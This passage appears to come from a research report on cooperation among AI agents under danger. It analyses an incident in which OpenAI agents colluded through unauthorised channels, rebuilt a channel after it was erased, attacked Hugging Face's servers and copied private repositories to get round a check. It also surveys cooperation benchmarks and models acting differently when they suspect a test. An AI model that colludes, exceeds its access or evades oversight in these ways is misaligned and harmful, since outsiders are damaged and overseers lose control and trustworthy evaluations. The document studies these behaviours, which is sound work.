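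OpenAI has confirmed part of this explanation. It trains its models to delegate work to subagents through an official tool, and it believes that unauthorised communication began when models applied this training to other situations. In rare cases during training, models improvised ways to collaborate without the tool, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training was also an important reason agents deferred to one another. In its published reports, OpenAI links the training only to the communication and doesn't say what caused the sacrifices.

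The many human stories in the training data about volunteers who die for their comrades may also have contributed. The agents' talk of honour, fairness and "permadeath" resembles those stories. If they were the main cause, older models and models from other developers should make similar sacrifices, since all of them learn from much the same human writing.

The available comparisons give this prediction little support. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who wasn't part of the investigation, said in Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models* that he wouldn't have expected such altruism from agents a year earlier. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, from a project that runs models from several developers side by side, reports that the project's agents often drifted from their stated goals but that it hadn't seen them do so to serve a collective. Anderson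 describes a separate incident in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, but he doesn't mention any that gave up their own tasks. Neither setting reproduced the pressure of impossible tasks and active recruiters, so the difference in behavior could come from the situation as well as the training.

Agents had been trained to collaborate and thought they had little to lose by helping, which together explain most of what the investigators saw. The training could have made them ready to help, and believing they had already failed would have removed their main reason to hold back. It is unclear whether the training worked through shared rewards or subagent habits. Even a single agent, KAM1196A, cited obedience, fairness and the benefit to the group at different times, so reading more transcripts may not settle the question.

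An experiment could help separate these explanations. A researcher could tell some agents that they had a good chance of passing and others that they had almost none, vary how many peers a sacrifice would help, and have a peer request it in only half the runs. If agents decide mainly by how much they would give up, their own chance of passing should have the largest effect. If they are deferring to peers, the request should have the largest effect. Agents trained on shared rewards should respond to the number of peers they could help, even when nobody asks. OpenAI could also compare versions of the model from before and after its training with subagents.

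### What the agents stood to lose

These agents gave up a score or the rest of a run, a much smaller loss than permanent elimination. Each run would have ended anyway when its budget ran out, and OpenAI could start new copies of the model whatever the score. Even the agent that accepted "permadeath" agreed only to lose any chance of completing its task. By contrast, some donors in the Energy Society shut down when they could otherwise have kept working. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would accept the deletion of its model, or its own permanent removal from a group with a long future.

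The group's actions eventually led OpenAI to stop all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July and to lock away its weights. If any agents identified with the model rather than with their own run, as some of Hao and Ho's models did, their cooperation helped bring about the outcome they had most reason to avoid. The investigators don't report that any agent foresaw this.

### Cooperation that lasted and did harm

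The group's cooperation was hard to stop. In the first week of July, OpenAI had erased an earlier channel between agents without recognising its importance, and new runs set up another within days. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out the next day. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

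New runs replaced many of the old ones, so this stability differs somewhat from that of a group whose members stay loyal through a crisis. The habit of cooperating may have survived more through the model's training than through any agent's memory. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model had trained while agents were already using an unauthorised channel.

This group's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, which harmed outsiders. The agents gained nothing either. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they spent days of work and sacrificed some of their own runs trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on. A tester who measured only persistence, generosity and the absence of free-riding would still have rated the group highly.

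## Choosing rules that help cooperation last

The designer of a planned group of agents can choose its rules, whereas nobody designed the rules under which OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face. Choosing the rules lets the designer change how much agents gain by cooperating without changing their goals. The options include letting the same agents meet repeatedly, publishing records of their behaviour, letting them give up some of their own gains to punish or reward each other, offering a mediator that acts for them, and enforcing contracts between them. Each option depends on agents being able to observe or enforce something, and danger can prevent this.

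### Four kinds of rule in the same games

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts across six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points.

The models played three games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

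The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
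| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without any rule, only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. In theory, all four kinds of rule can sustain full cooperation between self-interested agents, so the differences in their results mainly reflect how well the models used them. The ranking of the rules is provisional because the researchers ran each match-up only three times and tested only one or two versions of each rule. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, calls the results a starting point and says that other versions could change the ranking.

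The researchers also calculated what would happen if higher-earning models gradually replaced lower-earning ones. The average rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1.00 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no rule. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, by contrast, copying success in a small population favoured the model that made its groups fail. Whether selection spreads cooperators or exploiters therefore depends on the rules that determine agents' payoffs.

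### Repeated meetings and reputations

Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if agents remember what their partners did and are likely enough to meet them again. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the probability of another round must be at least 0.5. The main experiment used 0.8, and cooperation hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues tried 0.7 and 0.9. A self-interested agent should cooperate at all three levels, but an agent that ignored the probability would behave the same way. A test at 0.4, below the minimum, would help to tell them apart and would be more relevant to danger.

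With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see how a new partner treated others. Cooperation should withstand danger better this way than through repeated play between fixed pairs, because a good reputation is still useful after an agent's partner is gone. In the earlier example where agents had a 0.7 chance of surviving each round, fixed pairs couldn't sustain cooperation, but public records could make it possible if each survivor always found a new partner.

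A self-interested agent that expects to be eliminated gains little from a good reputation, so it should defect while it can. Reputation also depends on records of past behavior, and if agents keep these only in their own memories, each elimination may erase evidence that the others need.

In CoopEval, changing partners greatly reduced cooperation even though no agent faced elimination. One problem is that an agent that defected to punish an exploiter can look, in its record, just like one that exploited a cooperator. The fuller version of the record shows what a partner's earlier partners had done, and what their partners had done before that, which should separate the two cases. But agents did worse with it, perhaps because they couldn't make good use of so much history.

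Under the reputation rule, agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in their written reasoning for 58% of decisions, far more than under any other rule. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. An agent gains nothing from a good reputation if others respond to it this way. A few defectors can also damage many relationships if they keep switching partners.

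Cooperation under reputation also fell as the continuation probability rose, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff with the simpler record fell from 1.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 1.32 at 0.9. The models therefore don't seem to have calculated the future value of a good reputation, and designers shouldn't assume that reputation's theoretical advantage under danger will appear in practice. A shared standard for when defection is justified might help, but in CoopEval each agent had to judge this for itself.

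### Paying to punish or reward

An agent that punishes a defector usually gives something up, while the whole group benefits if the defector changes its behaviour, so each member may prefer to leave the punishing to others. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a simulation called SanctSim.

Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't, then decides how much of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the group's members share it equally. Members of the sanctioning group also receive 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 from that member.

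Suppose all seven join the sanctioning group. A member that contributes nothing saves 20 tokens but loses its 4.6-token share of what its contribution would have produced, so it gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, more than it gained. If one of the six doesn't punish, the penalty falls to 15, slightly less than the gain. Each punisher would gain 4.6 tokens a round if the free-rider started contributing 20, but would be better off still if someone else spent the token on punishment.

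The table shows the averages for each model. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning effort come from single runs, and the rest from five.

| Model | Contribution out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Chose sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
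| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

Four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than all the reasoning models. The o1-mini agents increasingly left the sanctioning group, and their contributions eventually collapsed. Every model preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people in the experiment that inspired SanctSim punished more often than they rewarded.

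Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can lead models to choose strategies that benefit them but harm the group. The evidence that reasoning is the cause is mixed. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although free-riding was also most common at high effort. In CoopEval, Gemini defected in single games with or without reasoning. CoopEval also told its agents to pursue their own points, while SanctSim gave them no goal. Some models may cooperate when given no goal but stop when told to act selfishly. CoopEval's newer models cooperated much more when the rules made it worthwhile, so good rules probably matter more as models get stronger.

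Danger could weaken sanctions by removing the agents that enforce them. If two of the seven members drop out, a free-rider gains 13.6 tokens, but the other four can take away only 12 by spending one token each. To cancel the gain, they would have to spend more when they may need their reserves to survive. A fine also has little effect on an agent with nothing left to lose, and could eliminate one that might have recovered. Rewards may be safer under scarcity, because each token spent reaches another member, while each punishment takes a total of 4 tokens from the punisher and the target.

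### Mediators that act for agents

A mediator makes cooperation conditional by acting for agents that choose to delegate their decision to it, under rules published in advance. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it could commit to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent whose partner delegates gets 3 by delegating too, and at most 1 by staying out. If its partner stays out, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than staying out, even in a single round.

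In CoopEval, each agent proposed a mediator, the agents voted on the proposals, and each agent then decided whether to delegate its move to the winning mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma and trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when they should have, so a mediator may work less well in a group that includes weaker models.

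A mediator works even if the agents never meet again, but it must keep running and act as promised. If it shares a server or budget with the agents, one failure could disable them all. Its rules must also account for agents that disappear. If a mediator cooperates only when all five original agents delegate to it, then after one is eliminated, it would start defecting on behalf of the other four. The designer could avoid this by having the mediator count only active agents, as long as it can tell an eliminated agent from one that has chosen not to delegate.

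### Contracts and collectable fines

A contract can change the payoffs directly, for example by fining agents for defecting. The table shows what an agent earns on average when two agents face the usual payoffs and this fine.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no fine | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, fine of 2.5 always collected | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Defect, fine of 2.5 collected 70% of the time | 3.25 | −0.75 |

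Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 point more if the partner defects. Any enforceable fine above 2 points for defecting therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does.

If the enforcer collects a fine of 2.5 only 70% of the time, the expected fine is 1.75. An agent that defects against a cooperator then earns 3.25 on average, more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. If the other agent defects, cooperating is still the better choice, so the contract still helps, but each agent does best by being the only defector. To make cooperation always the better choice, the designer must raise the fine above about 2.86 or collect a fine of 2.5 more than 80% of the time.

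A defector may disappear before it pays the fine. Taking a deposit before each round would solve this, but an agent with low reserves might not have enough points for one, so the contract could exclude the members most in danger. Giving the fine to the defector's partner can also protect agents that cooperate. With 2.5 points in compensation, an agent that has no reserve and needs 1 point a round can survive being exploited. The compensation doesn't weaken an agent's incentive to cooperate, because it depends only on what the agent's partner does.

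In CoopEval, agents proposed contracts that used payments between players, then voted on them. The winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma.

Agents can still accept an unfair contract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both averages varied widely between runs. In a game with elimination, a contract that raised the group's total could still eliminate one of its members. Enforceable contracts could also help sustain a price cartel, so the designer needs to check who loses from the cooperation as well as whether it lasts.

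### Adding competition between groups

Rivalry between groups might strengthen cooperation within them. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this with two teams of three agents playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents played everyone as individuals in one condition, only the rival team in another, and both teammates and rivals in the combined condition. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

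| Model | Repetition only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Combining the two helped Qwen3 and Phi-4, mostly because agents cooperated more with teammates. But the researchers also gave agents a different goal in each condition: the highest personal score in the first, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. When two teammates play, mutual cooperation earns their team 6 points, one defection leaves it with 5, and mutual defection gives it 2. An agent that cares about the team's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. The change of goal alone could account for much of the increase in cooperation.

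Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of each match, when the prompt hid the opponent's identity. In the combined condition, two of every agent's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unidentified opponent had a fair chance of helping the team. The increase therefore may not reflect broader trust.

No agent or team faced elimination. If the losing team had to shut down, its members would have more reason to protect one another, but also more reason to attack the other team. A designer who needs both teams to survive should be wary of using rivalry to strengthen cooperation.

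### Telling agents how alike they are

Agents that expect to make the same choice may cooperate even if they won't meet again and nothing enforces cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose an agent treats the similarity score b as the chance that its partner will copy its choice, and expects a partner that doesn't copy it to defect. Its average payoff is then 2b if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so cooperating is better when b is above 0.5. Not everyone accepts this reasoning, here or for copies of one model, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's.

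Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, but never when the score was higher.

The models were poor at judging whether a score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told some agents that their score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted such scores, but not always when the score was 100%. An agent that wanted to exploit others could therefore benefit from a false or irrelevant score.

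When the researchers calculated similarity scores from the models' actual answers to personality or moral questions, average payoffs reached about 0.72 on CoopEval's scale. When they used answers to difficult exam questions, payoffs were close to zero. The paper ranks the 0.72 result just above mediation, but it compares a result from a prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77. Similarity also did little to increase cooperation in games with more than two players.

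Similarity should help agents cooperate even if they will never meet again, which makes it attractive under danger. But a similarity score measured in calm conditions may become inaccurate when one agent is safe and the other is about to run out of energy.

### What researchers have tested under danger

No agent could be eliminated in CoopEval, SanctSim, the team tournament or the similarity experiments. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) used MoralSim to test whether agents follow moral norms when breaking them brings a higher payoff. MoralSim was the only experiment in this section that included a threat to survival.

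In one version, two companies repeatedly choose between selling a safe cleaning product and a cheaper one that harms the environment. If both choose the safe product, they split the customers equally. If only one does, it gets 25% of them. If both choose the harmful product, a scandal cuts the market to 60 customers, or 30 each. In some runs, a company with fewer than 20 customers in a month goes bankrupt and the simulation ends. In a market of 72, a company that chooses the safe product while its rival chooses the harmful one gets 18 customers and goes bankrupt, but it would get 30 and survive if it also chose the harmful product.

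Across the moral settings, the nine models' cooperation scores ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. All nine scored lower in the versions with a bankruptcy threat. In a statistical model predicting each agent's behaviour, the threat carried 14% of the weight for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only about 2% for GPT-4o. For both, the partner's behaviour carried more weight than the threat.

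Models that behaved better were often less likely to survive. When a bad choice could bankrupt agents, those run by GPT-4o-mini stayed above the threshold in 52% of rounds, compared with 100% for those run by Qwen3-235B. A moral norm alone therefore leaves the agents that follow it at risk of bankruptcy, whereas a fine paid to the victim could help keep them active.

MoralSim also included a contract without a penalty, in which two business partners had signed an agreement to report their earnings truthfully but could gain by lying. Most models cooperated more here than in the settings about privacy or the environment. Backmann and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a partner better than a competitor. The promise may also have helped, but it didn't make any model reliably honest.

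Researchers have also tested discussion and the universalization sentence in GovSim, guilt messages in DECIDE-SIM and laws in Rehm's lake simulation, all under some form of danger. None of these simulations included mediators or contracts like those that did best in CoopEval.

A useful next experiment would add elimination to CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. If each agent had a 0.7 chance of surviving a round and the game had a separate 0.9 chance of continuing, self-interested agents should defect in fixed pairs, but could cooperate if they moved to new partners who could see their public records. They should also cooperate under a large enough fine if the enforcer took a deposit in advance. If agents cooperated equally under all three rules and with no rule, habit would explain their cooperation better than the incentives would.

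## Judging whether a result shows stable cooperation

A finding that agents "kept cooperating under danger" means little unless the tester states how severe the danger was, how long it lasted and how many groups faced it. A claim precise enough to test might be that at least 95% of groups will keep sharing energy for 100 rounds while each agent has a 2% chance of elimination per round. A reader of a finished report can write down the claim that the experiment actually tested and compare it with the report's conclusion.

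### Designing the test

Experiments should vary severity and duration separately, as *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* does. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents picked apples from six trees, alongside a bot that always took too many. Each run had one, two or three shocks, which removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If no apples grew back, three shocks at 0.3 would leave about 34% of them and one shock at 0.7 would leave 30%. Comparing those two conditions therefore comes close to testing whether spreading a similar loss over time makes a difference.

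The design doesn't separate the effect of harder scenarios from the effect of accumulated memories, because every group met the nine combinations in the same order, mildest first, and the agents carried memories from one to the next. GPT-4 groups that couldn't communicate did worse as the scenarios got harder, but their memories may have contributed. A random order would separate the two effects.

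A tester also needs several comparisons to rule out other explanations.

| Condition | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same rules without danger | The agents would have cooperated or defected anyway |
| Unfamiliar partners, including other models | Cooperation works only between copies or old partners |
| An end that agents can't predict | Agents defect because the run is about to finish |
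| A shock, then a return to normal | The group only looks stable because its reserves haven't run out |

Leaving a run's length out of the prompt may not be enough to make its end unpredictable. If every run stops at round 60, agents that keep memories between runs can learn this, so the length should also vary.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because each can look good while cooperation is failing.

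| Measure | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first defection | The first round in which a member favours itself at the group's expense | Whether the group recovers from one lapse |
| Time to collapse | The round after which the resource or group can't recover | Waste, and harm to outsiders |
| Recovery | Rounds until cooperation matches that of an undisturbed group | Groups that never cooperated much |
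| Individual survival | The share of agents still active in each round | Members who survived by robbing or exiling others |
| Group welfare | Total payoff as a share of the most the group could have earned | Unequal shares |

Survival is the easiest of these measures to count, but it is often the most misleading. All ten agents in the first Gemini town survived despite hundreds of crimes, and some of Rehm's groups saved their lake by removing members.

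Papers also define survival differently. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) counts a group as collapsed once a single agent starves. If a fishing group lost one member in month five and then fished sustainably for the rest of the year, its survival time would be five months by that definition but twelve by GovSim's. The paper also measures efficiency, which is the actual harvest divided by the largest sustainable one. GPT-4o's fishermen in GovSim kept their fish stock from collapsing all year, but their efficiency was only about 59%.

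Averages can also hide a collapse. Unlike human groups, GPT-4 groups in the apple experiment tended to exhaust the trees, yet the two shared the apples about equally well and waited about as long between apples.

To measure recovery, the same researchers compare a disturbed group with an undisturbed baseline. If a shock strikes at time d, the group does worst at time f and the run ends at time r, the score for one measure is

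(d + F(f − d) + R(r − f)) / r,

where F and R are the group's average performance during the decline and the recovery, as a share of the baseline. The paper prints F and R as totals over time, but only averages give its stated score of 1 to a group that the shock leaves unaffected.

Suppose a shock hits in round 20, the low point comes in round 30 and the run ends in round 60. If the group averages 50% of the baseline during the decline and 90% during the recovery, it scores (20 + 5 + 27) / 60, or 0.87. If the same shock came in round 120 and the group responded identically, the score would be 0.95, because the extra calm rounds before the shock raise the average. A tester should therefore report the size of the drop and the time to recover alongside the score. With repeated shocks, it also helps to score each one separately, as *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent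 Systems* proposes, since a second shock may do more damage than an equal first one.

### How many groups, and for how long

If a group has a 1% chance of collapse in each round, its chance of lasting 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. For 95% of groups to last that long, the chance of collapse must be about 0.05% per round.

A small number of successful runs is weak evidence of stability. If each run has a probability p of collapsing, the chance that ten independent groups all finish without collapsing is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so ten successful runs rule out only collapse rates above roughly 26% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 runs without a collapse, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

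The sample size here is the number of groups, because members of a group share a resource and react to one another. They often survive or fail together, as they did in the first Emergence World towns that used a single model. A tester who treated ten groups of five as 50 independent trials would calculate an upper limit of about 6% instead of 26%. Even separate runs may not be independent, since OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated.

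Many short runs can't fully replace a long one. Ten runs of 100 rounds give 1,000 rounds of observation, but they provide little evidence about round 500 unless the risk of collapse stays constant. It may not. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes that agents follow their instructions closely at first, then gradually follow them less closely as they build new memories on summaries of old ones. A tester can check this hypothesis by comparing the collapse rate early and late in long runs.

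### Runs that end before any collapse

Some runs stop while the group is still intact, because the planned period ends, the budget runs out or the software fails. The tester then knows only that any collapse would have come later. Statisticians call such runs right-censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with patients still alive.

Suppose a tester plans ten runs of 100 rounds. Two groups collapse in round 30, four runs stop in round 50 when the budget runs out, one group collapses in round 80 and three reach the end. The estimated share of groups that last 100 rounds depends on how the tester treats the four unfinished runs.

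| Treatment of the unfinished runs | Estimated share intact after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Count them as collapses | 30% |
| Use them up to round 50 | 60% |

The last method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, is the best of the four. Eight of ten groups got through round 30, and three of the four still under observation got through round 80, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. It assumes the runs stopped for reasons unrelated to how the groups were doing. If the tester stopped them because the agents had begun to fight, the estimate would be too high.

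*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to a test of patience. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take 1 point and stop or keep waiting for 2 points at the end. Across 84,540 attempts with eight models, 17.6% of agents stopped early, about a third of them at the start. The overall rate alone would not show this early spike. The experiment involved no danger and no sacrifice for others, but time to first defection can be analysed in the same way.

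A tester must also decide beforehand how to treat unreadable answers, which are neither cooperation nor defection. Otherwise the tester could choose whichever treatment gives the better result. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which describes a similar waiting test, excludes unreadable answers under rules set in advance.

### Unwilling or unable

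Agents that stop helping may be unwilling to help or unable to organise it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in a setting where helping required no sacrifice. Ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. Each starts with ten of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. Agents can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as they like, and a public directory lists who holds what. Senders keep what they send, and agents earn revenue only from their own tasks. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

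The best policy is to request everything missing, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Software following this policy completed an average of 204 tasks. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the software sent all the requests and agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, but agents still had to ask for what they needed.

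They also tested three changes to the original setting. The first added a protocol that spelled out the best policy in three steps. The second paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid other agents' revenue, public system messages, and each agent's own earlier private notes. The table shows the percentage of the 204 tasks completed, averaged over five runs per condition.

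| Model | No changes | Requests automated | Answers automated | Protocol | Bonus | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
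| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. Its agents completed 95% of the possible tasks when the software answered requests for them, so they could evidently request information and use it. They completed 15% when the software made the requests and they had to answer. About 39% of their private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. One o3 agent described some information as "a great bargaining chip", although the rules didn't require trades. The bonus almost tripled o3's output.

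Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It did well when the software made the requests but poorly when the model had to make them itself, even though every request was guaranteed an answer.

The method doesn't separate the two causes as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues suggest. They also class o3-mini as unwilling, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over the requests, and unwillingness alone can't explain the drop. In the main results it answered 95% of requests when left to itself, though another table in the paper gives 70%, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. The volume of automated requests may have overwhelmed it, since its agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they already had everything they needed, down from 95%.

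The protocol told agents both how to do their own work and to answer others, so its gains are hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini, another model the researchers class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Hiding information helped five models substantially and hurt Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing revenues may have made some agents competitive, but agents also lost their old notes when information was hidden, so other explanations are possible.

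Yadav and colleagues found no significant relationship between cooperation and general capability, as measured by scores from a public ranking of chatbots. But they tested only eight models, and the data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The order of the models stayed mostly the same in runs of 10 and 30 rounds. Doubling the group to 20 agents raised total output for most models but not for DeepSeek-R1, so a result from a small group may not hold in a larger one.

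The same method would be useful under danger. In the Energy Society, for example, software could ask for a donation whenever an agent was about to shut down. If donations then rose, the earlier failure was partly due to agents not asking for help. If donations stayed low even though donors had plenty to spare, the donors were more likely unwilling to give. The software should send only a few requests, because too many could confuse the result.

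### Wording and assigned roles

PropensityBench tests how models behave under pressure by having them choose between a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. Sehwag and Siegel (2025) report in *Crumbling Under Pressure* that pressure raised the average rate of harmful choices from 18.6% to 46.9%. OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool 2.2% of the time without pressure and 10.5% under maximum pressure. When the tool also had a harmless-sounding name, the rate under maximum pressure was 40.3%, even though the models had the information that the consequences were the same under either name.

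A tester who used only the alarming name would conclude that o3 was fairly resistant to pressure. Tests of cooperation should therefore repeat each level of danger with several wordings, such as "shut down", "run out of energy" and "die", and report the results for each wording separately, because an average could hide a wording under which most groups collapse.

Testers should also change or remove the agents' roles, which is a better test than asking agents why they acted. In Bogdanov and colleagues' waiting test, agents gave reasons that suited their characters. Of the agents that gave in while playing a child, 54% cited impulse or craving, compared with 19% of those playing an older person. Letting agents see what their peers did had almost no effect on how often they gave in, yet 5% of those that gave in when they could see their peers cited them as the reason. A tester who relied on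 such explanations could wrongly conclude that defection was spreading.

### Models that suspect a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the second pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations in real use. Every model did worse in the test.

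Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10 to 37 percentage points in a test of whether agents respected warnings. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose, whether correct or incorrect, changed the results substantially.

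One newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, did respond to a simple notice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This result may be compatible with the earlier finding, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. But the experiment used a single environment, so it can't show how Fable 5.2 would respond in a test of cooperation.

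Reading transcripts isn't enough to tell whether agents suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, whether or not the models mentioned a test. Anthropic looked for such internal signs in Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked them to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

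The effect of suspecting a test may often be small. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little influence on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A test can also be useful even when models suspect it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models which did better in the warning test also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank them. It was much less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

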